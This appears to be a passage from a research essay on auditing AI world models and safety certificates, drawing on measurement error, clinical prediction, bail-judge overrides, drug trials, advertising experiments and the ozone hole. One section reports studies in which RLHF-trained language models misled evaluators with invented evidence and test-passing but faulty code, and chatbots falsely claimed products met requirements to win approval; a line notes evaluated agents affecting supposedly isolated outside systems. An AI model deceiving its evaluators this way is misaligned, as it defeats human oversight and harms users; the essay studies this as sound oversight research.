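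*Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) compared past measurements and recommended values of fundamental constants with later ones, and found that the reported uncertainties were consistently too small. According to figures from the study given on the blog Overcoming Bias, 7% of 306 estimates of particle properties were off by more than their 98% confidence intervals allowed, when only 2% should have been. In seven other sets of 14 to 40 estimates each, the share ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%.

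Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, examined a much larger collection, about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. For two measurements *x*₁ and *x*₂ of the same quantity, with standard uncertainties *u*₁ and *u*₂, he calculated

*z* = |*x*₁ − *x*₂| / √(*u*₁² + *u*₂²).

For example, 100 ± 3 and 110 ± 4 differ by 10, and their combined uncertainty is 5, so *z* = 2. Calculating *z* doesn't require knowing the true value. If researchers had judged their uncertainties correctly and errors followed a normal distribution, *z* would exceed 2 in about 5% of comparisons and would almost never exceed 5. The table also includes a separate set of measurements of physical constants.

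| | *z* above 2 | *z* above 5 | Value of *z* that 95% of comparisons stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from a normal curve | 4.6% | 0.00006% | 1.96 |
| Medical research | 18% | 2.0% | 3.5 |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | 3.7 |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% | 4.0 |
| Physical constants | 22% | 7.8% | 7.2 |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% | 9.0 |

Physicists' uncertainties for the constants would have had to be almost four times as large for 95% of comparisons to fall within the usual limit of 1.96. Across the fields in the table, disagreements above 2 were roughly three to eight times as common as they should have been, and disagreements above 5 were roughly 35,000 to 210,000 times as common. An auditor who is slightly overconfident about ordinary errors may therefore be far too confident about extreme ones, which matters because safety certificates often concern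 extreme events.

Bailey attributes large disagreements mostly to systematic effects that nobody expected. At LEP, a particle collider near Geneva, physicists spent five years measuring the mass of the Z boson without realising that trains were affecting their results. Better monitoring then revealed unexplained changes in the collider's magnetic field. After a long investigation, the physicists traced them to current leaking from an electric railway through the ground and along the collider's vacuum pipe. No one would have found this omitted cause by rereading the equations for the magnets.

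Bailey distinguishes such "unknown unknowns" from mistakes, where researchers think they know something that is false. This is similar to the distinction between undeclared omissions and misstatements. But unknown unknowns and mistakes can both produce a large *z*, so we can't tell from his figures how much of the overconfidence comes from omissions.

The comparisons between laboratories may be the best guide to an audit of something new. In them, several laboratories measure the same thing without knowing the expected value or one another's results. They disagreed more often than particle physicists did, even when national laboratories compared important measurement standards, where *z* exceeded 5 in 6.2% of cases. Particle physicists usually know what earlier experiments found, and Bailey notes that the resulting expectations may influence their results. The laboratories and methods also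 differed, so expectations may not explain the whole gap. Still, agreement between auditors deserves less weight if they have already seen one another's conclusions.

Auditors can also use these records to correct for errors that no one has identified. Bailey found that curves with much heavier tails than the normal curve fit the data well. The chance of a *z* above 5 is 3.8%, or about 1 in 26, under one of the curves he uses for comparison, but less than 1 in a million under the normal curve. If an engineer claims that a load limit is safe because it is five standard uncertainties away from the breaking point, an auditor could use the heavier tail to estimate the risk. She would have to assume that the engineer's errors resemble those in Bailey's collection, which is uncertain for a new world model written by an AI system. The correction also can't cover omitted effects, since nobody measures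 them.

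## Comparative studies: judging decisions before their effects are known

A correction based on past errors can make an auditor less sure of a model, but she can't learn from it what the model lacks. Someone who looks at the concrete decision might notice what is missing. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, and Recht (2025) retells it in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*. A table of past behaviour shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. The table has no entry for broken legs, so the prediction is still 90%, while anyone who has seen the professor will put the chance near zero.

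The observer also relies on a model, though an unwritten one. She knows how a broken leg affects a person's plans, so she only has to notice the plaster cast. In Washington, reviewers who noticed the lead pipes would still not have known what chloramine would do to the pipes, because hardly anyone's unwritten model included Pb(IV). A reviewer can find a missing mechanism by looking at a concrete decision only if she already has some idea of that mechanism.

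### Human judgement against formulas

Meehl accepted that a clinician might spot a broken leg that a formula missed, but he wanted to check such insights by counting how often the clinician's predictions came true. Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes his tally of 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strictly one chose them. In all but one, the formula was about as accurate as the clinician or more so.

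Two later meta-analyses pooled many more comparisons. Grove and colleagues (2000) covered clinical and other predictions about people, and Aegisdottir, Cook and colleagues (2006) covered mental health practitioners. The percentages below come from Recht's summary, and the counts in brackets are calculated from them.

| | Comparisons | Formula better | About equal | Person better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
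| Grove and colleagues | 136 | 46% (about 63) | 48% (about 65) | under 6% (about 8) |
| Aegisdottir and colleagues | 48 | 52% (about 25) | 38% (about 18) | 10% (about 5) |

Grove and colleagues called formulas and clinicians "about equal" when the gap between them was less than roughly five percentage points. When the formulas won, they also tended to win by a larger margin than the clinicians did when they won.

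Recht argues that the method of scoring makes this result almost inevitable. Take a group of people whose recorded data are identical, and suppose that a share *q* of them will reoffend. A formula that predicts "yes" for everyone in the group is right for a share *q*. A person with the same data can't tell the members of the group apart. If she predicts "yes" for a fraction *r* of them, she will on average be right for a share

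*rq* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*).

When *q* = 0.9, the formula is right 90% of the time, while someone who says "yes" to 90% of the group and "no" to the rest is right only 82%. Saying "yes" to everyone, as the formula does, is most accurate whenever *q* is above one half.

This argument does not apply to a broken leg, because the broken leg is an extra piece of data that divides the group. In several of Meehl's studies the clinicians did have extra data, and it helped them surprisingly little. In one, counsellors at the University of Minnesota predicted the grades of 162 new students using an interview, personality and interest tests, and an eight-page form. A clerk predicted them from each student's rank at school and score on an aptitude test. The counsellors' predictions correlated with actual grades at 0.35 in one group of students and 0.69 in another, compared with 0.45 and 0.70 for the clerk's.

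In another study, 14 counsellors interviewed 543 students for up to an hour each. Eleven counsellors were less accurate than a two-variable formula, and the other three weren't significantly better. Counsellors who knew the formula's prediction also tended to do worse than the formula alone, which suggests that departing from it reduced their accuracy on balance, although this result was only borderline significant.

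### Noticing a factor and weighing it

A reviewer can notice everything a formula lacks and still predict less accurately than the formula does. Suppose Professor Glotz has a broken leg on 10 out of 1,000 Fridays and stays home on all 10. On the other 990 he goes to the cinema 90% of the time. A formula that always predicts a visit is right on 891 of the 1,000 Fridays.

An observer notices all 10 broken legs. She also makes 30 exceptions for things that turn out not to matter, such as a cough, and is right about only 3 of those. Her total is 877. In a study of predictive accuracy, the formula would beat her, even though she detected the missing cause every time it acted.

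The result changes if a wrong prediction on a broken-leg Friday does 20 times as much damage as any other mistake. The formula's errors then do 299 units of damage and the observer's do 123. Safety reviews are often like this, because a missed hazard usually does far more harm than a needless delay. The meta-analyses are therefore weaker evidence against reviewers than they appear from the counts. They are still good evidence that reviewers will raise many false alarms, and an organisation that gets too many may stop listening.

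Reviewers may do better if they supply the factors and let a formula weigh them. In a study described in Pollock's notes, skilled judges read first interviews with clients and rated specific features of each case. A crude index built from these ratings correlated at 0.52 with the clients' later progress in a new sample of 47. When the same judges predicted progress directly from the interviews, they did no better than chance and didn't agree with one another. If the same holds for AI decisions, a reviewer who thinks of the pipes should ask the modellers to add them to the world model and rerun the verifier, instead of adjusting the certified risk by intuition.

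Meehl also limited his claim to questions with a short list of possible answers, such as whether a parolee will reoffend. According to Recht, he thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions. "What else might chloramine do?" is one such question. Researchers can score a prediction only if they have chosen which outcome to record, so these comparisons don't measure how well reviewers notice omitted effects.

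### Judges who override an algorithm

Meehl wanted to know whether some clinicians consistently beat the formula or the best of them had just been lucky. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) investigates a version of this question among bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The judges decide which defendants to release before trial, and by law they may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. An algorithm adds up points for factors such as age and previous convictions, then recommends release or detention.

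Judges can override the recommendation for any reason. In 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020, 62 judges overrode it 18% of the time. They detained 12% of the defendants whom the algorithm would have released, and released 54% of those it would have detained.

A judge could reduce misconduct just by detaining more people, without being any better at predicting it. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, for example, they compared her results with the results of releasing the 80% the algorithm scored as least risky.

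This comparison requires knowing what detained defendants would have done if a judge had released them. The court assigned cases to judges roughly at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. For defendants below a given risk score, the researchers related the misconduct rate among those each judge handled to the judge's release rate. They then extended the trend to an imaginary judge who releases everyone below that score.

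On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the remaining 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random.

These shares depend on the extrapolation. If the researchers had only assumed the best and then the worst about every detained defendant, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. Several other ways of extrapolating gave similar results, which makes the finding more credible. The estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify the top 10% reliably.

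The good and bad judges treated the algorithm's inputs in much the same way, overriding it about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on those inputs. To find out what else the judges were using, Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that predicted each group's release decisions from the inputs alone. The good judges did better than the predicted version of themselves, so whatever they added to the inputs was useful, while the bad judges did worse than theirs, which means they added mostly noise.

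The bad judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an address in another state. They also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, they gave far more importance to demographic factors such as race than the good judges did, and less to mental health, drug use and money. The good judges had about as many years of experience as the bad judges, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

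Angelova and colleagues cite other studies with mostly similar results. Hiring managers who often overrode a test ended up with worse employees, and many doctors who departed from guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat chose no better than at random. In one exception, doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people do, perhaps because they know more.

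The bail study is good evidence on how often private information outweighs the error that comes with it, but weaker evidence on whether people notice what a model lacks. The judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing. Much of what the algorithm ignored was in that report, including details of the charges and any signs of mental illness that an official had recorded. The judges only had to decide how much this information mattered, and most of them still did worse than the algorithm. The study measured only the net result of each judge's overrides, so even a judge who did badly overall may have correctly spotted some "broken legs", decisive facts that the algorithm ignored.

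These judges' hearings generally lasted less than five minutes. A panel with weeks to consider one important AI plan should do better. But its good members would be harder to identify, because the test that separated good judges from bad ones needed thousands of decisions with known outcomes, and nobody will have such a record for rare disasters.

A developer could limit the damage from poor reviewers by letting them block plans the verifier has passed but not approve plans it has rejected. A little under half of the judges' overrides released someone the algorithm would have detained, which corresponds to approving a rejected plan and would be forbidden under this rule. But blocking a plan can also do harm. A panel that stopped the switch to chloramine would have left Washington with more of the by-products the switch was meant to reduce.

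### Evaluators misled by AI outputs

Developers often train AI systems to win people's approval, whereas nobody writes a bail report to win the judge's approval. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a language model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to get high predicted ratings. This training can improve the outputs or make bad outputs look better.

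Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured both effects in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, evaluators had three minutes to judge a language model's answer to a question about a long passage, and could see the passage and two possible answers. In the other, they had ten minutes to judge a computer program and could run it on their own test cases. The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, one using ratings collected for that task and the other using ratings from a general chatbot website. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could count the evaluators' mistakes before and after training.

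| | Verdicts that were wrong, before → after | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific ratings | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general ratings | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | up by 18.3 percentage points |

Training raised approval by 6 to 14 points but barely made the outputs more correct. After the model was trained on the task-specific ratings, evaluators choosing between two answers were wrong more than half the time. The model had learned to defend wrong answers with selected or invented evidence. The programming model wrote less readable code that passed the simple tests people tend to try but failed on harder inputs.

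A model trained on approval can learn to exploit reviewers' blind spots, much as a planner can exploit what its world model omits. Keeping the final reviewers out of the training may not prevent this. Wen and colleagues' evaluators hadn't supplied the ratings used to train the question-answering model, but they shared the weaknesses of the people who had.

These were small language models from 2023 and the evaluators were in a hurry, so we can't infer from the rates how often a current system would mislead a careful panel. The evaluators could also get the information they needed from the passage or by running the program, so their mistakes were failures to check an output. Noticing a mechanism that nobody has described is a different task. The evaluators often approved wrong outputs with high confidence, but the payment scheme discouraged them from answering "50%", and Wen and colleagues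 warn against treating the answers as true probabilities. We therefore can't use these answers to judge whether reviewers of decisions are more or less overconfident than auditors of models.

### Feedback before and after a simulated outcome

Newer work suggests that the timing of feedback is part of the problem. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that someone who rates advice immediately has to predict how following it will turn out. Her prediction depends partly on what the AI system has just told her, so the system can earn a higher rating by making her too optimistic. Their remedy is to simulate what happens after she acts on the advice and show her the result before asking for a rating.

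The researchers tried this with chatbots that advised on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each case the chatbot could see a table of three options with their prices and features, but the user couldn't. A shopper who wanted a television with 8K resolution, for example, would have to ask the chatbot which ones had it. They trained some chatbots on immediate ratings and others on ratings given after a simulated outcome. A larger language model played the users and evaluators during training.

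A decision's "true utility" was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that didn't meet the requirement. For a suitable purchase, it was the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable option scored 1. As the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while true utility fell below zero. In one example, no television on offer had 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two did, while the one trained with hindsight said that none did.

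Liang and colleagues then tested two of the shopping chatbots on 200 people, who rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

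When people had only the advice to judge, they rated the two chatbots almost equally. Learning one fact about the outcome made it obvious which chatbot was serving them badly. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, people's first ratings did not correlate significantly with the true utility of their decisions.

This is strong evidence that reviewing decisions before their effects are known can miss harm that reviewing them afterward catches. But the shoppers knew what they wanted and could see from the outcome whether they had got it. They lacked a fact about a product, and the study didn't test whether they would notice a harm outside the stated requirement, such as a television that overheats.

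Simulated hindsight is also limited, unlike observed outcomes, to the consequences that its world model contains. Liang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, feedback given after simulated outcomes generally reduces misalignment, even if the simulation comes from the AI system's own world model. This is because errors in that model don't depend on what the system tells the user, so the system gains nothing by distorting her expectations. This addresses manipulation but doesn't correct omissions in the model. If planners in 2000 had simulated ten years of chloramine with a model that had no variable for lead, reviewers would have seen ten years of clean water and might well have become more confident. Liang and colleagues caution that a simple simulation may not capture complicated causal chains over long periods.

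### Measuring what reviewers notice

A review panel reduces risk by blocking harmful plans that a verifier has passed because the world model is inadequate. Its benefit depends on the share of those plans it blocks, and none of these comparisons measures that share. A judge's error rate on bail decisions isn't an estimate of it, and neither is an evaluator's error rate on questions whose answers are in the text.

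The experiment on apartment prices came closer, since the researchers knew what the formula handled badly and could see whether people corrected for it. A test for AI decisions could use old proposals whose hidden mechanism was discovered only later, mixed with proposals that turned out to be harmless. Reviewers who didn't know the outcomes would see only what was on file at the time. They would list what might go wrong with each proposal and give a probability that it was safe. If the researchers gave half of the reviewers the proposal and the other half the world model behind it, they could compare what each group noticed and how overconfident it was.

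## Trials and case histories: judging decisions by their observed effects

Reviewers can probably learn more about what a model lacks from a decision's observed effects than from reviewing the decision in advance, because they can measure a harm without knowing its mechanism. How useful this is depends on whether they can tell what would have happened without the decision, and on how much harm occurs before they find out.

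### Why a randomised trial includes unknown pathways

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets a treatment. Write *Y*(1) for a person's outcome with the treatment and *Y*(0) for the same person's outcome without it. Nobody can observe both, but random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything that came before the trial, including things no one recorded. Apart from chance differences, which shrink as the groups grow,

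average outcome with treatment − average outcome without it = average of *Y*(1) − *Y*(0).

*Y*(1) is a person's outcome if treated, however that outcome comes about. The difference between the groups therefore includes the effects of every pathway from the treatment to the measured outcome, including those nobody has thought of.

The formula for omitted-variable bias, β + γδ, leads to the same conclusion. If the missing variable *z* existed before the decision, as a patient's general health does, random assignment makes δ zero on average and the bias disappears. If *z* is a consequence of the decision, such as a change in heart rhythm, δ isn't zero and the trial still gives β + γδ, which is now the right answer because it is the whole effect of the decision.

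Suppose a drug prevents two deaths per 100 patients in a way its makers understand, and causes five in a way they have never considered. A trial would show three extra deaths per 100 patients. Researchers couldn't tell from that number what caused the deaths, and if they had recorded only blood pressure, they might have seen no harm.

The calculation also assumes that treating one person doesn't change another person's outcome. If researchers gave more polluting cars to a random half of a city's households, both halves would breathe the same dirtier air, so comparing them would show no harm.

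### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra beats starting in the heart's lower chambers are more likely to die suddenly. Encainide, flecainide and moricizine suppress these extra beats, so cardiologists hoped the drugs would save lives. In their causal model, the drugs reduce extra beats, and fewer extra beats lead to fewer sudden deaths.

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to test the model. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, 27 clinical centres began enrolling patients in June 1987, after an encouraging pilot study. Doctors first gave the drugs openly to find out which patients responded. Those patients were then randomly assigned a drug or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. The first step of the model therefore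 held for the patients in the trial, since the drugs had already suppressed their extra beats.

In April 1989 the trial's safety board reviewed the interim results and was surprised to find that 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The investigators stopped both drugs. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) reports that, after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

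| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

Patients on the drugs were 2.4 times as likely to die, with about one extra death for every 21 people treated. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that a later trial of moricizine also ended early because of extra deaths and cardiac arrests.

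The model left out a way the drugs themselves contribute to fatal rhythm disturbances. In a heart with scarred tissue or a poor blood supply, a drug that suppresses harmless extra beats can help to set off or sustain a lethal rhythm. A 2025 review, *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, attributes the extra deaths to these two conditions. The trial's investigators had detected the harm and stopped it, but they still described the mechanisms as unknown when they published their final results.

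However, *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes that safety data from 1980 and 1985 had already linked flecainide to new rhythm disturbances, especially in people with heart disease, and describes CAST as a response to this. An auditor who knew those data could have asked why the model left this pathway out. But she couldn't have worked out from the model that the harm would outweigh the benefit, whereas the trial measured the balance directly.

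The result also depended on the choice of outcome. If the investigators had counted only extra beats, the drugs would have looked successful, and the analysis would have omitted their effect on deaths. Counting serious but nonfatal problems would also have missed the harm, because the two groups had similar rates of nonfatal rhythm disturbances, fainting and heart failure. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* says a general strength of trials is that they can measure the outcomes people care about instead of substitutes for them.

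Doctors still needed a model to apply CAST's result to other patients. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide* criticizes treatment guidelines for extending the ban to related drugs and other kinds of heart disease without relevant data. Only 19% of CAST patients had had a narrowed artery opened with a catheter, and another 19% had had bypass surgery, so the result may not hold for patients treated today. *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias* adds that doctors turned to other drugs with serious side effects. Both reviews favor wider use of flecainide, but CAST can't show whether they are right about patients it didn't include.

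### Adjusted estimates against experiments in advertising

Trials are slow and sometimes impossible, so analysts often try to estimate the same effects from ordinary records by adjusting for differences between people. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer tested how well this works in *Close Enough?* (2022), using 663 advertising experiments that ran on Facebook in the United States from late 2019. Each had at least a million users in the group eligible to see the advertisement.

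Facebook randomly assigned users to a test group or a control group. Users in the test group could see the advertisement if it won an automated auction for space on their page. If it won an auction for someone in the control group, Facebook showed the runner-up instead. The difference between the groups therefore measured the campaign's effect on whatever the advertiser recorded, such as page views or purchases. Because most experiments recorded several outcomes, the researchers had 1,673 effects to compare.

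The analysts then set the control group aside and acted as if the advertiser had run an ordinary campaign. In the median experiment, 77% of the test group had seen the advertisement, so they could compare these users with the 23% who hadn't. But the two groups differ because people who spend more time online see more advertisements and also buy more online, and because Facebook aims advertisements at people it expects to respond.

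To correct for this, the researchers used more than 5,000 facts about each user, including age, activity, interests, past purchases and Facebook's own prediction of how the user would respond. They tried two methods. *Matching* compares exposed and unexposed users who had a similar predicted chance of seeing the advertisement. *Double machine learning* also predicts how likely each user is to buy, and combines the two predictions to reduce certain biases.

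The table gives results as *lift*, the percentage by which an advertisement raises the rate of some action among those who see it. If 1.1% of them bought the product and 1% would have bought it without seeing the advertisement, the lift is 10%.

| Outcome | Median lift in experiments | Median estimate from matching | Median estimate from double machine learning | Median error of double machine learning |
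|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 173% | 83% | 115 points |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 176% | 58% | 103 points |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 64% | 24% | 57 points |

The last column is the median size of the error across individual campaigns, so it doesn't equal the gap between the medians. For final steps, a typical error was more than ten times the typical effect. When an experiment showed a statistically significant effect, the estimate from double machine learning differed significantly from it 75% of the time. Both methods usually came closer to the experimental result than a simple comparison of exposed and unexposed users did, but not close enough.

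Gordon and colleagues think the problem lies more in the data than in the methods. Facebook didn't keep records of each auction, so they couldn't fully model why one user saw an advertisement and a similar user didn't. They suspect that fixing the estimates would require such data, but they couldn't test that. If they are right, this was a declared omission. They knew what kind of information they lacked but still couldn't correct the estimates without it.

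An auditor might still have caught the worst estimates, but would have needed results from earlier experiments to compare them with. The median lift across all the outcomes was 9%, and Gordon and colleagues cite a similar figure from 432 experiments on Google's advertising network. Someone who knew these trial results would doubt an estimate of 173%, much as a careful reader could have doubted the flu vaccine's apparent benefit.

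Advertising is also an unusually hard case because the effects are small and the platform deliberately shows advertisements to the people most likely to buy. Errors in other fields may be much smaller. A quarter of the experiments were too small, with less than a 50% chance of detecting a 10% lift. The experiments also measured only what advertisers had chosen to record on their own websites, so a purchase prompted by an advertisement would count as a success even if the buyer later regretted it.

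Developers wouldn't need to randomise every decision to check a model this way. In Waikar's *Here's a Cost-Effective Way to Tell If Your Digital Ads Are Working*, which describes later work by the same researchers, Zettelmeyer advises advertisers to run experiments "some of the time". Similarly, the operator of an AI system could pick a small share of low-stakes decisions at random, replace the system's choice with the usual practice, and see whether the difference in outcomes matches the world model's prediction.

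### The Antarctic ozone hole

Researchers cannot run a randomised trial on the atmosphere. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases once used widely in refrigerators and aerosol sprays. In 1974 chemists proposed that CFCs release chlorine high in the atmosphere, where it destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* (Solomon, 1999) reviews the events that followed.

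The models of the time included only reactions between gases, and they predicted that chlorine would destroy ozone mainly at an altitude of about 40 km. Most ozone lies much lower, between about 10 and 30 km, so scientists expected total ozone to fall by only a few percent, sometime in the twenty-first century. The models gave no reason for special concern about Antarctica.

These predictions were right about the processes they included. By the late 1990s, ozone near 40 km had fallen by about 10%, as predicted. But in 1985, Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin reported far larger losses in the Antarctic spring in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*. UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole* states that by 1984 the ozone layer over Halley, a British research station, was about two thirds as thick as in earlier decades.

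The models lacked reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles. Much of the chlorine that CFCs release ends up in hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which don't attack ozone. In the extreme cold of the polar winter, thin clouds form between about 12 and 25 km. The two compounds react with each other on the cloud particles and produce chlorine gas. When sunlight returns in spring, it splits the gas into chlorine atoms, which repeatedly destroy ozone. The same cloud chemistry removes the nitrogen dioxide that would otherwise bind the chlorine again. The missing reactions were an omitted cause, since total ozone was the quantity the models were built to predict.

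Farman and colleagues also describe how the omission escaped notice. Researchers had built one-dimensional models for a latitude of 30° north, and others often accepted the results "by default" as estimates for the whole world. If someone had stated the assumption that Antarctica behaves like 30° north, a polar scientist could have challenged it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1974 | Chemists identify CFCs as a major source of ozone-destroying chlorine |
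| Late 1970s | Spring ozone over Halley begins a steady decline |
| 1978 | John Noxon reports an unexplained shortage of nitrogen dioxide in polar air |
| 1982 | Researchers publish satellite observations of the polar clouds |
| October 1983 | Ozone at Halley falls below 200 Dobson units for the first time |
| August 1984 | A NASA team starts to process its satellite data for October 1983 |
| May 1985 | Farman and colleagues publish the Halley measurements |
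| 1986 | Solomon and others propose the reactions on cloud particles |
| 1987 | Field measurements confirm the role of chlorine, and governments sign the Montreal Protocol to phase out CFCs |

According to RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, NASA's software flagged the low ozone readings and the team there noticed them. In a popular version of this history, the software threw them away and nobody there noticed. The software marked values below 180 Dobson units as suspect because no one had ever observed any below 200. One Dobson unit corresponds to a layer of pure ozone 0.01 mm thick. When the number of flagged readings jumped, the team compared them with data from the South Pole, where a ground instrument showed about 300 units. Those ground readings were wrong because the instrument's operators had read the wrong channels. By December 1984 the team trusted the satellite enough to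 submit a conference abstract, but Farman and colleagues published before the conference took place. RealClimate blames poor communication between research groups more than excessive faith in software.

Physics Today's *The Antarctic ozone hole* states that nobody anticipated the interaction of chemistry and polar weather that caused the hole. But people had already observed parts of the mechanism. The explorer Robert Falcon Scott described a brilliant polar cloud in his diary in 1911. Solomon thinks scientists might arguably have predicted the hole if they had understood the shortage of nitrogen dioxide that Noxon found. The models included nitrogen dioxide, and Noxon's measurements disagreed with them years before anyone reported the ozone loss.

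### When observed effects reveal an omission

Heart drugs, advertisements and CFCs differ in how well people could learn from their observed effects. Observed effects can reveal an omission in time to limit the harm if they meet five conditions.

- Somebody measures the quantity that changes.
- The change appears soon enough for people to act on it.
- It happens often enough to stand out from chance.
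- People can attribute it to the decision.
- They can reverse the harm, or at least stop it.

Omitted effects most often escape this kind of review because nobody measured them. Unlike runtime monitors and simulated hindsight, reviewers can collect complaints, hospital records and other information that no model was built to use, but they still have to decide where to look.

Delay matters most when people keep repeating a decision before its first results arrive. In CAST, an average of ten months of follow-up was enough to reveal the harm. Manufacturers kept producing CFCs for years while chlorine built up in the stratosphere. An AI system that makes thousands of decisions a day could commit people to many of them before a slow harm appeared.

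The rarer an effect is, the more cases a trial needs to detect it. With death rates like those in CAST, a trial needs about 370 patients in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If both rates were a hundred times lower, it would need about 40,000 in each group.

Randomisation largely settles what caused an effect, but the ozone researchers had no control group and had to rule out rival explanations one at a time. Some scientists thought that ozone-poor air was rising from below, but measurements of other gases showed that the air was sinking. Others blamed nitrogen oxides from a peak in solar activity, but instruments found unusually little nitrogen oxide over the Antarctic. The chlorine theory implied high levels of chlorine monoxide, a product of ozone destruction, and in 1987 researchers measured about 100 times as much as predicted by models that included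 only gas-phase reactions. This strong evidence of the cause came about two years after the discovery of the ozone loss was published.

Phasing out CFCs didn't repair the ozone layer quickly, because CFC-11, a common type, stays in the atmosphere for about 50 years. NZ Herald's *Ozone layer 'healing', on track to recover by mid-century, UN says* reports that the UN's weather agency credits the Montreal Protocol with phasing out over 99% of the production and consumption of the substances it controls. Yet the 2026 hole reached 10.5 million square miles, the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, and researchers expect recovery by the 2070s, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). Unusual weather enlarged the hole, but it would have been larger still without the phase-out.

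In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed evaluations in which AI agents' actions affected outside systems. The evaluators had assumed that the test environments were isolated, and these effects showed that they weren't. The error was a misstatement rather than an omission, because isolation was a definite claim that someone could have checked.

### What a run of safe decisions can show

Safety certificates often concern events so rare that reviewers may see none. Suppose each decision causes a certain harm with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of no harm in *n* decisions is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is so high that this chance is only 5%, then

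*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3,

and for small *p* this gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. A higher rate would make a clean record even less likely, so 3/*n* is an upper limit on the rate with 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this *rule of three* to surgeons who have not yet had a disaster with a procedure, provided that *n* is above 30. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a particular complication can conclude only that it occurs in less than about 1% of them.

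To support a limit of 10⁻⁶, an AI system would need about three million decisions without harm, which would take 300 days at 10,000 decisions a day. If one harmful outcome occurred, it would need about 4.7 million decisions. If reviewers noticed only half of the harmful outcomes, a record with no observed harm would have to be twice as long to support the same limit.

The conditions must also stay the same, as they must for a model's record of predictions. If the developer updates the AI system after six months, the record no longer applies directly to the new version. If a mechanism acts only in a drought or a financial crisis, three million decisions in one calm year are closer to one observation than to three million.

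The limit can mislead people who use it as an estimate, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper bounds may backfire in later calculations. Suppose an existing procedure fails 0.5% of the time and a new one has worked in all of its first 300 uses. The rule of three gives the new procedure an upper limit of 1%, so someone who treats that as its failure rate will reject it. But a Bayesian who initially treated every failure rate as equally likely would expect 0.33%, and another common starting assumption gives 0.17%. The paper recommends using whatever is known about the procedure and considering the full range of possible rates. For an AI system, this would again require some model of how it might fail.

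Observed effects are much better at refuting a certificate than at confirming one. If a certificate correctly puts the risk at 10⁻⁶ per decision, the chance of any harm in the first 1,000 decisions is about 0.1%. A single harmful outcome among them would therefore be strong evidence that the certificate was wrong, even if no one yet knew what the world model had left out.
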